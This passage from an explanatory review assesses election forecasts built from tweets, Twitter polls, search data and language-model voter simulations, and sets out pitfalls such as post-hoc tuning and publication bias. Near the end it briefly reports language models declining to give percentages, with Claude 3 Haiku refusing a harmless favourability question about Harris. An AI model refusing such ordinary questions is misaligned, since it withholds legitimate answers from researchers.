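This may have happened because supporters write mostly about their own party, so a count of mentions depends heavily on how much each party's supporters tweet. In the original study, Tumasjan and colleagues looked at accounts with "CDU" or "SPD" in their names and found that more than 80% of each group's tweets mentioned its own party. In 2009 the six established parties' shares of tweets happened to be close to their shares of the vote, but the Pirates' share of tweets was about 17 times its share of the vote.

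### Other dates

Jungherr and colleagues also changed the dates, leaving the Pirates out again so that the results would be comparable.

| Tweets from | Average error, in points |
|---|---|
| 13 August to 19 September (the original dates) | 1.51 |
| 20 August to 19 September | 1.62 |
| 27 August to 19 September | 1.82 |
| 3 to 19 September | 1.90 |
| 10 to 19 September | 2.17 |
| 17 to 19 September | 3.34 |
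| 13 August to 27 September (election day) | 2.13 |

The original dates gave the smallest error of the seven periods. Jungherr and colleagues could find no reason for choosing them, since 13 August was an ordinary Thursday and 19 September was a Saturday eight days before the vote. Some of the larger errors come from short periods, which contain fewer tweets. But the period that ran until election day had the most tweets, and its error was still 0.6 points higher than the error for the original dates.

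All seven errors are smaller than the 3.75-point error from assuming the previous vote would repeat, so the choice of dates matters much less than the choice of parties. But it does affect the claim that counting tweets was nearly as good as polling, because only the two longest periods ending on 19 September had errors within the pollsters' range.

### The reply

Tumasjan, Sprenger and colleagues (2012) stood by their conclusions in *Where There is a Sea There are Pirates*, saying that their data and analyses supported them well. Gayo-Avello (2012) reports in *I Wanted to Predict Elections with Twitter* that they also argued that Twitter should complement polls rather than replace them, and that the forecast had not been their main finding. Gayo-Avello was unconvinced, and pointed out that the title of their first paper began "Predicting Elections with Twitter".

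He also thought they were toning down their earlier claims, which is only partly fair. The 2010 paper had already proposed Twitter as a complement to traditional forecasting, in a passage that Jungherr and colleagues quote. But it had also claimed that counting tweets was nearly as accurate as polls, and that claim depends on the choice of parties and dates.

Jungherr and colleagues expected the defence that everyone knew the Pirates had no chance of entering parliament. They replied that people probably knew this from polls, so the tweet count would still depend on polls. A stronger defence is that the six parties counted were the ones already in parliament, a rule anyone could have applied in August without looking at a poll. The rule would have been fair if the researchers had announced it before the vote, but a method that excludes new parties can't predict whether one is about to enter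 parliament.

Jungherr later compared the 2009 votes with several other measures, including hashtags and the number of people using them. *Tweets and votes, a special relationship* reports little, if any, systematic relationship between the votes that parties and candidates received and the tweets about them.

### The next German election

*Digital Trace Data in the Study of Public Opinion* (Jungherr, Schoen and colleagues, 2017) tried the method again on the 2013 election, using tweets from 1 July to election day, 22 September. It included eight parties, among them the Pirate Party and the Alternative für Deutschland (AfD), a new party opposed to the euro.

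| Method | Average error, in points |
|---|---|
| Polls | 1.07 |
| Repeating the 2009 vote | 3.58 |
| Counting party names | 7.36 |
| Counting party hashtags | 9.68 |
| Counting positive tweets, labelled by hand | 13.08 |
| Counting positive tweets, by Hopkins and King's method | 14.79 |
| Counting hashtags that mark support for a party | 16.77 |

Counting only positive tweets made the prediction worse, even when people had labelled them. German users show approval of a party with hashtags in the style of "#cdu+", and supporters of two small parties, the AfD and the Pirates, used them especially often. Those two parties together had 78% of these positive hashtags but 7% of the vote.

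The published counts can also be used to test the rule of including only parties already in parliament. Without the AfD and the Pirates, the CDU has 21% of the mentions and 38% of the votes, and the FDP has 22% of the mentions and 5% of the votes. The average error over the six remaining parties is 7.7 points, more than four times the error in 2009.

Jungherr and colleagues attribute the FDP's many mentions to its defeat in the Bavarian state election shortly before the national vote. A forecast that stopped counting mentions before the Bavarian election, as the 2009 study's eight-day gap would have required, might have been more accurate. But even with half as many mentions of the FDP, the forecast would have put the CDU's share about 14 points too low. Jungherr and colleagues also calculated the error for each day of the campaign and found that no other choice of dates would have made the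 forecast accurate.

Researchers conclude that tweets measure attention to politics, and that this attention rises with scandals and defeats as well as with success. Attention and support happened to match for the six parties in 2009, but not in 2013.

### Six Senate races

Metaxas and colleagues tested the published methods on six contested races for the US Senate in 2010. One method counted tweets that named only one of the two candidates. The other used a word list to label tweets as positive or negative, and then calculated a candidate's share like this:

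share = (positive tweets about the candidate + negative tweets about the opponent) / all positive and negative tweets about either

The table gives each winner's share of the two-candidate vote and the estimates from the two methods. Estimates with the right winner are in bold.

| Race | Winner | Votes | Counting tweets | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Massachusetts | Scott Brown | 52.4% | 46.1% | **53.5%** |
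| Colorado | Michael Bennet | 50.9% | 26.3% | **63.3%** |
| Nevada | Harry Reid | 53.1% | **51.2%** | 48.4% |
| California | Barbara Boxer | 54.1% | **57.9%** | 47.8% |
| Kentucky | Rand Paul | 55.7% | **95.3%** | **56.9%** |
| Delaware | Chris Coons | 58.6% | 32.1% | 38.8% |

Each method was right in three of the six races, the average expected from tossing a coin. But at least one of the methods was right in five of the races, so a researcher who chose the better method for each race after the vote could report five correct predictions out of six.

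The Massachusetts race shows how easily this can happen by accident. Over the whole collection Brown had 53.3% of the tweets, within a point of his share of the vote. This looks like a success until the tweets are separated by date:

| Period | Brown's share of tweets |
|---|---|
| Six days before the vote | 46.1% |
| Election day (20 hours) | 50.1% |
| Ten hours after the vote | 70.3% |
| Whole collection | 53.3% |

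The count of tweets from before the vote pointed to a loss for Brown. A third of the tweets about him came in the ten hours after the election, when people were discussing his victory. This leakage from the outcome made the total look like a correct forecast. Metaxas and colleagues noticed it because they checked when the tweets were posted.

The sentiment method did better in Massachusetts, with an error of 1.1 points, but this was probably luck too. When the researchers compared its labels with their own on more than a thousand tweets, it was right 37% of the time, and random guessing among three labels would be right about 33% of the time. It also labelled 369 of 925 tweets from a smear campaign against Brown's opponent, Martha Coakley, as positive. Gayo-Avello's other paper on these data, *Limits of Electoral Predictions Using Twitter*, likewise reports no correlation between the methods'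 results and the 2010 outcomes.

### Failures that nobody publishes

Suppose six teams had each studied one of these Senate races, tried both methods, and published only if one of them worked. Five papers would have reported success and none would have reported failure, although neither method did better than chance.

Most published studies report success partly because failed studies tend to go unpublished, which researchers call the file-drawer effect. Suppose 40 teams test a useless method and half of them get the right winner by luck. If all 20 successful teams publish but only 4 of the others do, 83% of the published studies will report success. Gayo-Avello adds that the effect reinforces itself. Once most published results are positive, readers expect success, and anyone who reports a failure has to prove that the method is at fault.

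Gayo-Avello found that every study in his review was written after the election. He counted 14 attempts at prediction, of which seven succeeded. One success was the German count, and the other six came from the Senate races, where Metaxas and colleagues also reported their failures.

Working after the election creates a second problem, even for a single honest researcher. There are many reasonable ways to do the analysis, and the result shows which of them work. For the German election, a researcher could choose any of seven periods, include or exclude the Pirates, and count tweets or people. That makes 7 × 2 × 2, or 28, versions of the same forecast. If each version had a 5% chance of looking impressive by luck and the versions were independent, the chance that at least one would look impressive is:

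1 − 0.95^28 = 0.76

The real chance is lower, because versions that use the same tweets give similar results, but it is still well above 5%. A reader who sees only the chosen version can't tell how many others there were. Gayo-Avello thinks some of the positive results may come from unintentional data dredging, meaning a search through many analyses until one fits. A researcher can do this without trying all 28 versions, by starting with a sensible choice, seeing a poor result, finding a good reason to change the dates, and stopping when the result looks right.

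Huberty's model for the US House beat the incumbency rule only when the results were already known, which shows why a forecast published in advance is a harder test.

### Google Flu Trends

The same problem affected Google Flu Trends, a much better-funded project unrelated to elections. Google launched it in 2008 to estimate from searches how many Americans were visiting doctors with flu-like symptoms. Official figures from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) took a week or two to appear, so a faster estimate would have been useful.

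Ginsberg and colleagues (2009) described the method in *Detecting influenza epidemics using search engine query data*. They took 50 million common searches, tested how closely each had followed the CDC's past flu figures, and kept the 45 that together fitted best. On later data held back for testing, their estimates had an average correlation of 0.97 with the CDC's figures.

Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues (2014) explain in *The Parable of Google Flu* that this method was flawed because it fitted 50 million searches to only 1,152 data points. With so many candidates, some searches were bound to match the flu figures without having anything to do with flu. Searches about high school basketball matched well because the basketball season is in winter, and Google's researchers had to remove them by hand. Lazer and colleagues describe the first version as partly a flu detector and partly a winter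 detector. That version missed the 2009 swine flu pandemic, which began outside the usual flu season.

Google then revised the model, but from August 2011 it overestimated in 100 of 108 weeks, and in early 2013 its estimate was more than double the CDC's. Projecting forward from three-week-old CDC figures would have been more accurate. Lazer and colleagues think changes to Google's search service, such as new suggestions for related searches, also affected what people searched for.

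Google Flu Trends had passed a test on later data, which most of the election studies never attempted. But the test covered about one flu season, which is not enough to separate signs of flu from signs of winter. Google published its estimates as it made them, so everyone could see when they failed.

### Placebo tests

In medicine, a placebo is a treatment with no active ingredient, which shows how much patients improve without the drug. In *A Critical Evaluation of Tracking Public Opinion with Social Media*, Ferg, Conrad and Gagnon-Bartsch (2021) applied this idea by running the same analysis on tweets that should have nothing to do with politics, to see how good a result it could produce by chance.

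Researchers first collected 1,000 tweets a day containing the word "Trump", from his inauguration in January 2017 to August 2019. They scored the tweets with the sentiment program VADER and compared the daily average with Trump's approval rating in the polls. As in earlier studies, they could average the scores over 1 to 45 days and shift them up to 30 days forwards or backwards against the polls. Of the 2,745 possible combinations (45 × 61), they chose the one with the highest correlation.

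The best correlation was 0.516, which looks moderately strong. But it came from the longest averaging period allowed, 45 days, and the largest time shift allowed, which compared the tweets with approval ratings from 30 days earlier. If the relationship were real, Twitter would be a month behind the polls and so no use for forecasting them.

For the placebo test, they took a random sample of 5,000 tweets a day on any subject and found 497 words and symbols that appeared every day, leaving out common words such as "the". They analyzed the tweets containing each one in the same way as the Trump tweets, including the search for the best combination. Of the 497, 23 (about 4.6%) correlated more strongly with presidential approval than "Trump" did. Among the strongest were "wanted", "enough" and "17".

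The result for the Trump tweets is only just significant by the usual convention, which requires that chance would produce such a result less than 5% of the time. Ferg and colleagues conclude that any signal is very weak. Without the placebo words, a reader could not have known that searching thousands of combinations can often produce correlations of 0.4 or 0.5 even when there is no real relationship.

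Ferg and colleagues describe a Dutch study by Daas and Puts in which messages containing the Dutch words for "the" and "a" followed consumer confidence as closely as messages about the economy did. They also report that Conrad and colleagues re-examined the link between tweets about "jobs" and consumer confidence, which O'Connor and colleagues had found in 2010. The link did not last beyond the original period, and small changes in how sentiment was measured drastically altered it.

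Ferg and colleagues found a clearer signal when they followed 4,189 politically active users through the 2016 election. They saw changes in how often Democrats and Republicans tweeted and in the mood of their tweets. Following the same people removes the problem of a changing mix of users. The results show that tweets can reflect how those users feel about an event, but not how the country will vote.

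### Rules for a fair test

Metaxas and colleagues argue that a forecasting method should be an algorithm and that researchers should fix all its settings before the election, because the right settings always seem obvious afterwards. Gayo-Avello adds that elections happen virtually all the time, so anyone with a method should predict a future one. Their advice and the cases above suggest five rules.

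- **Publish the forecast before the vote.** It should be dated, public and final. If the researcher publishes several versions, she should say in advance which one counts.
- **Fix the parties or candidates.** The rule for including them should not depend on the result. Counting every party on the ballot is the strictest choice. A researcher who excludes small parties because of the polls should describe the forecast as partly based on polls.
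- **Fix the dates, the keywords and the way of counting.** This includes how to remove spam, whether to count posts or people, and what makes a post a vote. The collection should end before the polls close, so that nobody's reaction to the result can get in.
- **Name the baseline and the measure of success.** For vote shares, the baseline could be the previous result, and the measure the mean absolute error against the real votes. Gayo-Avello advises against using polls as the standard of truth.
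- **Repeat the test in other elections and report every result.** The German count worked for six parties in 2009 and failed in 2013, and a study of either election alone would have given the wrong impression of how reliable it was.

In the invented race for mayor, the researcher could publish her forecast of 59 to 41 for Marsh a week before the vote, along with her keywords, her dates and a promise to compare her error with the error from assuming a repeat of the last result. After Doyle won, she could not change her method to count only posts from the final weekend, or only posts with a photograph, because they fit the result. She could still use either rule in the next election if she announced it beforehand.

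A method for predicting elections from social media may need to change between elections. Metaxas and colleagues expect candidates and campaigns to learn which signals forecasters use and to manipulate them, so a formula that worked once may later fail. Platforms and their users also change. A forecaster can reasonably update her method for each election, as long as she finishes before the vote and keeps earlier failures in her record.

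## How have online signals done since 2016?

Forecasts from social media have been less accurate on average than established polls, according to *Electoral and Public Opinion Forecasts with Social Media Data* (Skoric, Liu and Jaidka, 2020), which pooled 437 estimates from 74 published studies. But accuracy varied a good deal by method, and the best group of methods missed by only about two points.

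Some estimates came with a mean absolute error and others with R², the share of the variation in the real results that the estimates account for (1 is perfect). In the table, "structure" means everything about a post except its words, such as the number of mentions, likes and replies, and who is connected to whom.

| Method | Average error, in points | Number of estimates | Average R² | Number of estimates |
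|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word lists | 6.4 | 30 | 0.69 | 14 |
| Structure | 5.0 | 103 | 0.62 | 114 |
| Word lists and structure | 4.8 | 5 | 0.61 | 22 |
| Trained sentiment models | 3.6 | 74 | 0.41 | 51 |
| Trained sentiment models and structure | 2.1 | 20 | 0.82 | 4 |

Trained models were nearly three points more accurate than word lists, and adding structure to them reduced the error to 2.1 points. The second gain is less certain because it is based on only 20 estimates. Skoric and colleagues report a standard deviation of 0.94 points for the structured models, but across the five methods, this figure shrinks with the square root of the number of estimates, as a standard error would. If 0.94 is a standard error, the true average error for structured models could be anywhere from about 0.3 to 4.0 points, which overlaps with the range of 2.7 to 4.6 for trained models without structure.

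The two scores also rank word lists differently, since word lists have the largest error but a higher R² than trained models. This can happen because R² is high when estimates rise and fall with the results, even if they are far off. Suppose a candidate wins 40%, 50% and 60% of the vote in three districts, and a forecaster's estimates are 60%, 65% and 70%. Plotted against the results, the estimates fall on a straight line, so R² is 1, although they are 15 points too high on average. Skoric and colleagues prefer R² because it varies less from study to study. But nobody can fit the line until the votes are counted, so the error is more useful to a forecaster.

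Another 69 of the 232 errors measure the distance to polls rather than votes. They average 3.9 points, compared with 4.8 for forecasts of vote shares. Nearly all the evidence comes from Twitter, which supplied 210 of the 232 errors. Blogs had a much smaller average error, 1.4 points, but from just three estimates.

Publication after the vote probably makes all these averages too low. Suppose a method misses by 2 points in half the elections where researchers try it and by 6 points in the other half, so its true average is 4. If researchers publish every good result and a quarter of the bad ones, the published average is:

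(1 × 2 + 0.25 × 6) / (1 + 0.25) = 2.8

Pooling more published studies makes the estimate more precise, but it converges on 2.8 rather than 4. The effect could well be largest for the method that looks best, because a model that combines sentiment with likes, replies and network links gives researchers more settings to adjust once they know the result.

### What do posts add to polls?

In *Predicting the 2020 US Presidential Election with Twitter*, Caballero (2021) called it short-sighted to build a forecasting model without polls, and tested whether tweets could improve on polls. The model used 884,391 tweets with hashtags such as #Trump and #JoeBiden from the last 20 days of the campaign. For each day and candidate, Caballero scored the tweets with the sentiment program VADER, multiplied each score by the tweet's likes, retweets and writer's followers, and added up the results. Two other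 measures recorded how strongly users reacted to the candidate's own tweets. The model combined these measures with the previous day's RealClearPolitics polling average to predict the current day's average.

Caballero trained five algorithms on the first 12 days, picked the one that did best on the next three, and tested it on the last four. It correctly predicted that Joe Biden would win, and its predicted vote shares were 1.85 points off the result. The polling average on its own was 1.5 points off, which gives the model a skill of 1 − 1.85/1.5, or −0.23. Caballero considers the test inconclusive because it covered so few days.

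More days of data might not have helped much, because the model, like Bovet and colleagues' Twitter trend, learned to match the polls, including their errors. The polls also changed little over the period, so there was little for the tweets to explain. On five consecutive days in mid-October, Biden's polling average was 51.7, 51.2, 51.3, 51.3 and 51.3. Repeating the previous day's figure would have missed by an average of 0.15 points.

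Caballero also describes a study by Sabuncu and colleagues of 10 million tweets from the autumn of 2020. They reported an error of 1.52 points and concluded that their method was more accurate than polling. Caballero calculated that the polling average did equally well.

How much posts can add depends on how good the polls already are. If the errors of two forecasts are unrelated, the best combination gives more weight to the more accurate one, and its typical error is:

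combined error = (poll error × post error) / √(poll error² + post error²)

Suppose forecasts from posts are typically off by 5 points. In a race where many polls together are off by 2 points, adding the forecast from posts reduces the error to 1.86 points, a gain too small to notice. In a race with one old poll that is also off by 5 points, adding it reduces the error to 3.5 points. The real gain would be smaller, since people who avoid pollsters may also be quiet online, and the forecaster has to guess the right weights from earlier elections.

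The case for using posts is therefore strongest in places that pollsters neglect. In 2017 the political scientist Nick Beauchamp published a study that used the text of tweets to predict state polls and fill the gaps between them. This is a sensible use of posts because the polls supply the level of support, and the posts only need to vary with opinion from state to state and day to day. However, *Analyzing and Estimating Support for U.S. Presidential Candidates in Twitter Polls* (Scarano, Vasudevan and colleagues, 2024) cites Beauchamp's study as showing that such data have limited value for estimating opinion in the states.

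Another favourable result comes from the 2012 US Senate races. According to Caballero, MacWilliams built a model from the number of people who liked each candidate's Facebook page and the number who interacted with it. The model predicted the results better than the combined polls in five of the eight weeks studied. Vepsäläinen and colleagues later studied Facebook likes in Finland's 2015 election, covering 2,146 candidates and 2.7 million likes. Candidates with more likes got more votes, but incumbency and ordinary polls were each better predictors of who would be elected.

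### A forecast before the British election of 2015

Few researchers have published a complete forecast from tweets before the vote. Burnap, Gibson and colleagues did so for the British general election of 7 May 2015, setting out to follow Gayo-Avello's advice. Their paper, *140 Characters to Victory?* (2015), is dated the day before the election, but the forecast dates from 9 March and uses 13.9 million tweets that named a party or its leader.

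Burnap and colleagues removed tweets that named more than one party or leader, since their software could not tell which one the writer was praising. They also removed clearly negative tweets and added up the sentiment scores of the rest. Some search terms picked up irrelevant tweets. When annotators checked a sample, only 19.4% of the tweets containing "Greens" were about the British party, and most of the others were about the Australian one, so the researchers scaled the Green Party's total down to match.

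Each party's share of the total became its forecast share of the vote. To turn votes into seats, the forecasters calculated each party's national change in vote share since 2010 and applied it in every constituency. In Halesowen and Rowley Regis, the Conservatives had won 41.2% in 2010 and Labour 36.6%. Subtracting their national losses of 6.8 and 0.7 points gave 34.4% and 35.9%, so the forecast gave the seat to Labour. The same method gave the Liberal Democrats an impossible −3.8% there.

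| Party | Share in 2010 | Twitter forecast | Share in 2015 | Forecast seats | Seats won |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 36.1% | 29.3% | 36.8% | 285 | 330 |
| Labour | 29.0% | 28.3% | 30.4% | 306 | 232 |
| UKIP | 3.1% | 23.8% | 12.6% | 5 | 1 |
| Liberal Democrat | 23.0% | 4.4% | 7.9% | 21 | 8 |
| SNP | 1.7% | 9.2% | 4.7% | 9 | 56 |
| Green | 1.0% | 2.3% | 3.8% | 1 | 1 |
| Plaid Cymru | 0.6% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 3 | 3 |

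The forecast was a parliament with no majority and Labour as the largest party, but the Conservatives won a majority. Across the seven parties, the mean absolute error was 4.4 points, compared with 4.6 for repeating the 2010 result, so the skill was about 0.05. The tweets reflected the two biggest changes of the election, the collapse of the Liberal Democrats and the rise of UKIP, which campaigned to leave the European Union, but the forecast gave UKIP nearly twice its real share. The final polls were also wrong, since most showed the two main parties about level.

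The forecast for the Scottish National Party (SNP) shows most clearly what goes wrong when tweets have no location. Scotland casts less than a tenth of British votes, so an SNP share of 9.2% would have meant that nearly every Scottish voter chose the party, which should have won it almost all of Scotland's 59 seats. But the method added the SNP's national gain of 7.5 points to every constituency in Britain, and in Scotland this was enough for only nine seats. Burnap and colleagues saw before the vote that nine was too low, but they kept the larger sample because only about 1% of tweets came with a precise location.

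Their forecast is useful evidence because they could not change it after the election. If they had done the analysis afterward, they would have had good reasons to treat Scotland separately and to count tweets about UKIP differently, and the published error would have been much smaller.

A forecast made in advance can also look better than it is. Caballero reports that Budiharto and Meiliana used tweets to predict the winner of Indonesia's 2019 presidential election before the vote, but did not publish the forecast's error. The president was running against the man he had beaten in 2014, so predicting that he would win again would also have been right.

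### Polls run on Twitter itself

Twitter polls let users vote on a question with up to four answers, so researchers don't have to guess what a tweet means. Scarano and colleagues collected 1,753 polls about the 2016 and 2020 presidential races, with just over a million votes in total. These included polls asking whom people would vote for and polls asking who would win.

The typical poll had Donald Trump at about 60% in both years, but his actual two-party share was 48.9% in 2016 and 47.7% in 2020. The most popular polls were the furthest off, which is an extreme case of Meng's Big Data Paradox. The 15% of polls with the most votes received 92% of all votes, and their median was 69% for Trump in 2016 and 86% in 2020.

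Votes in Twitter polls are anonymous, so Scarano and colleagues studied the users who had liked or retweeted the polls. They used software to estimate these users' age and sex, as well as their politics, which it inferred from the accounts they followed. The users leaned heavily Republican. About 17% of the accounts that retweeted the polls were probably bots, compared with 4% of the accounts that wrote them. The polls usually listed Trump first, but this made no measurable difference to the results once the researchers accounted for who was taking part.

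They then corrected the results in two steps. First, they fitted a formula that predicts Trump's share in a poll from the kinds of people who engaged with it. In the 2020 formula, Trump's predicted share rose by 3.8 points for every 10 in 100 people who were Republicans rather than moderates. Second, they put the make-up of the real electorate into the formula. If Republicans were 70% of the people engaging with a poll but 38% of voters, with moderates making up the difference, this step would lower Trump's share by about 12 points.

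The correction reduced the error from more than 10 points to 0.9 points in 2016 and 1.9 points in 2020. The table compares these errors with those of two rules that use no tweets.

| Estimate of Trump's two-party share | Error in 2016, in points | Error in 2020, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Typical Twitter poll | About 11 | About 12 |
| Corrected Twitter polls | 0.9 | 1.9 |
| Repeating the previous result | 0.9 | 1.2 |
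| Predicting a tie | 1.1 | 2.3 |

The correction removed most of a very large bias, which shows that the polls contained some information about how different groups vote. The main patterns were also the same in both years. But recent presidential elections have been so close that an error of one or two points is easy to achieve. Scarano and colleagues also took the make-up of the electorate from exit polls, which interview people as they leave the polling station, whereas a forecaster would have to guess it before the election. American exit polls gave the correction a further advantage, because the organisers adjust them to match the official count and they therefore contain information about the result.

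### Retweets and state results

In *Retweeting patterns reveal partisan asymmetries in information sharing*, Li, Wan and colleagues (2026) analysed 543 million retweets and quoted tweets about the 2020 election to estimate users' political leanings from the news they shared. They scored each news outlet from −3 (extreme left) to 3 (extreme right) and gave each user the average score of the outlets they had shared. They then assigned each user who mentioned a state in their profile to that state.

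The ratio of left-leaning to right-leaning users in a state had a correlation of 0.84 with Biden's lead there. Li and colleagues could classify 46 of the 50 states correctly by choosing the cutoff ratio that best separated the states Biden won from those he lost. Assuming that every state would vote for the same party as in 2016 gives the right result in 45.

The dividing line lies at about 2.9 left-leaning users for every right-leaning one. All 25 states that Trump won fell below it, and so did four that Biden won (Nevada, Arizona, Georgia and New Hampshire). Twitter's users were well to the left of the voters, so a forecaster who set the line at one to one before the results were known would probably have given Biden several states he lost. The line can be reused in a later election only if the mix of users stays the same, but Twitter has changed owners and many of its rules since 2020.

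Li and colleagues also fitted a more detailed model, based on which groups of users shared which kinds of outlet. They started with 30 combinations and kept the seven that were most consistently useful when they repeated the analysis on resampled sets of states. The strongest was extreme-right users sharing extreme-right outlets, which was more common in states where Trump did well. The final model's result matched the actual winner in 47 of 50 states, all except Michigan, Nevada and Arizona, and the model accounted for 83% of the variation in winning margins across the 38 states used to fit it.

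When Li and colleagues tested the method on states left out of the fitting, the figure fell to 45%. The drop measures overfitting, and they rightly give more weight to the lower figure. It is still well above zero, and none of 10,000 repeats with the results shuffled between states did as well. So the pattern is real, but a state's 2016 margin predicts its 2020 margin much better than this method does.

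Li and colleagues also made no forecast and leave prediction to future work. Their tweets run from December 2019 to February 2021, three months after the vote, so some of the sharing was a reaction to the result. As in the study of Georgia's counties, the states left out of the fitting voted in the same election as the states used in it. A test of forecasting would fix the seven combinations and their weights, apply them to tweets from before the 2024 vote, and compare the error with the error from assuming that each state repeats its 2020 margin.

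### What researchers can no longer check

That test would now be hard to run. In mid-2023 Twitter ended researchers' free access to its data, which had made the whole field possible. Scarano and colleagues were using a service called Botometer to detect bots, and it shut down as a result in the middle of their study. They had scores for only 35% of the people who had liked the polls and 6% of the followers of the accounts that posted them.

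Researchers had never had equal access to Twitter data. Caballero, then an undergraduate, could not use the full archive that Twitter opened to academic researchers in January 2021. Twitter's rules also let researchers publish only the identification numbers of the tweets they had collected, so others had to download the tweets again. One public collection for 2020 lists 868 million tweets. Caballero's ordinary account allowed 500,000 downloads a month, so retrieving them all would have taken about 145 years.

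Even researchers with far better access recover only part of an old tweet collection. Li and colleagues started with about 1.6 billion tweet ID numbers and ended with 543 million usable records, partly because they left out replies and partly because some tweets were no longer available. If one side's supporters deleted more tweets or lost more accounts than the other's, the remaining tweets would give a different picture of the campaign than a forecaster would have had at the time.

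The closure makes it harder to check old claims as well as to make new forecasts. Jungherr and colleagues had collected their own tweets, so they could repeat the 2009 German count with another party and other dates and show its weakness. Anyone who doubts a forecast of the 2024 election would have to buy the same data or rely on what the forecasters choose to share. Cerina's PoSSUM shows that forecasting from current posts is still possible on a smaller scale.

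### Simulated voters

Some researchers now use language models to simulate voters. They describe a person to the model, ask how that person would vote, and repeat this for thousands of descriptions that together resemble a state's population. For the 2024 election, they had to work without posts, use old ones, or collect a small number of new ones.

*ElectionSim* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) started with 171 million tweets posted in 2020 and kept about a million users who had written more than 30 posts in English. Classifiers estimated each user's age, sex, race, ideology and party. For each state, the researchers drew users whose traits matched those of the state's population, whether or not they lived there. They then gave a language model each user's traits and some of their posts, told it that it was a real person living in that state, and asked how it would vote.

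The first test of the method used the 2020 election and added one component at a time. The table shows how many contests each version predicted correctly. GPT-4o mini was tested on only 15 battleground states because of the cost.

| Language model | Random users | Users matched to the state | Matched users with their posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 (of 51) | 26 | 38 | 43 |
| Qwen 2.5 (of 51) | 26 | 43 | 46 |
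| GPT-4o mini (of 15) | 10 | 12 | 12 |

Random Twitter users gave results no better than tossing a coin. Most of the improvement came from matching users to each state's population, including its shares of Democrats and Republicans. Adding posts helped the two open models call five and three more states correctly, but it did not help GPT-4o mini, whose vote share estimates became slightly worse. With ten times as many simulated voters, Qwen 2.5 called 47 states correctly, compared with 46 for simply repeating the 2016 map.

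The language models' training data probably included the 2020 results, so even this comparison makes the method look better than it is. Zhang and colleagues suspect that this exposure helped GPT-4o mini when it was given no posts. *A Large-Scale Simulation on Large Language Models for Decision-Making in Political Science* (2024) also warns that success on the 2020 election may show only that a model learned the result in training, so it tests its own method on the 2024 election.

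The 2024 election was therefore a better test. Zhang and colleagues forecast the same 15 battleground states in an appendix, which seems to date from before the vote because it disclaims any wish to influence the election. They called 12 states correctly but wrongly predicted that Kamala Harris would win Michigan, Nevada and Pennsylvania. Predicting that every state would vote as it had in 2020 would have got nine right, so the forecast had a skill of 0.5.

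The forecast did much worse on vote shares. It gave Harris 61.6% of the two-party vote in Nevada and 39.3% in Arizona, but she won between 47% and 50% in each of the seven closest states. The researchers also seem to have misread their own forecast. The paper's text gives Harris eight of the 15 states and an advantage in the election, but its table gives her seven. With the table's results in those 15 states and the actual results everywhere else, Trump would have won by 272 electors to 266.

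Bradshaw, Miller and Warnick (2024), in *LLM Generated Distribution-Based Prediction of US Electoral Results, Part I*, predicted state results without modeling individual voters. They asked a language model what percentage each candidate would win in each state and recorded the probability it gave to every whole number from 0 to 100. They used these probabilities to calculate each candidate's chance of winning the state. The model's predictions for 2020 were within half a point of the results on average, as expected, because it had already seen those results.

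For 2024, in a paper dated the day before the vote, the same method gave Harris a 95% chance of victory and predicted that she would win by 303 electors to 235, but she lost. The states Biden won in 2020 were worth exactly 303 electors in 2024, so the model, whose training data did not cover the 2024 election, predicted the same total as a repeat of 2020. The 95% was also too confident because Bradshaw and colleagues multiplied the states' probabilities together as if errors in different states were unrelated. The same assumption helped produce the 99% odds for Hillary Clinton in 2016.

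*FlockVote* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used no posts either. The researchers created 1,000 simulated voters for each of the seven swing states from census and religious statistics, and gave the model short summaries of the candidates' positions on the economy, immigration and abortion. In the simulation, Trump won every swing state except Nevada, which Harris won by 0.17 points.

Zhou and colleagues published their results about a year after the 2024 election, and the results depended on choices that a forecaster could not have checked before the vote. Given the same information about Georgia, two of six language models predicted that Trump would win the state, which he did, and four predicted Harris. The version of Qwen used for the main results was one of the two that predicted Trump, but it put him ahead by 10 points when his real lead was about 2. A version released five months later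 put Harris ahead by 16. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that picking the more neutral version was "critical to our success".

Small changes to the instructions mattered just as much. Harris's simulated support in Pennsylvania ranged from 36.2% to 58.6% across eight neutral descriptions of the campaign that differed in wording and detail. Some simulated voters switched sides when the answer form listed the candidates in a different order. Zhou and colleagues report these problems and describe their system as a laboratory for studying simulated voters, which is a more modest claim than being able to forecast elections.

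| Forecast for 2024 | What the model received | Published | Swing states right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Tweets and traits of users from 2020 | Apparently before the vote | 4 of 7 |
| Bradshaw and colleagues | Names of the state and candidates | The day before the vote | 1 of 7, judging by the total |
| Zhou and colleagues | Census traits and policy summaries | A year after the vote | 6 of 7 |
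| Repeating the 2020 map | Nothing | | 1 of 7 |

Trump won all seven swing states in 2024, so anyone who expected him to do a little better than in 2020 could have called all seven correctly. PoSSUM missed only one contest nationwide, doing better than any of the other three methods. Unlike them, it used recent posts from real users and adjusted its sample with the previous results.

Researchers have also asked language models to estimate public opinion directly. *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (2025) put election questions to about a dozen models almost every day of the campaign. *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (Parikh, Cen and Podimata, 2026) compared five polls by major organisations with those models' estimates of the share of voters who would have a favourable opinion of each candidate.

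All nine model set-ups that gave usable answers about Harris overstated her popularity, by 10% to 40%. The median estimate was that about 60% of voters viewed her favourably, while the polls showed opinion almost evenly divided. Estimates from GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo were above 80%. The errors for Trump were smaller (5% to 10%) and were overestimates or underestimates depending on the poll. Models with web search were no more accurate overall.

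These models were from 2024, and the researchers asked them simple questions without trying to get the best possible forecast. Newer models given current polls might do much better. Parikh and colleagues had to leave out some models that would not give percentages. Claude 3 Haiku answered the question about Trump but refused the one about Harris. Cerina had the same trouble with later versions of GPT-4o. A forecaster who wants to repeat a successful method in the next election now depends on both the company that owns the posts and the company that owns the model.
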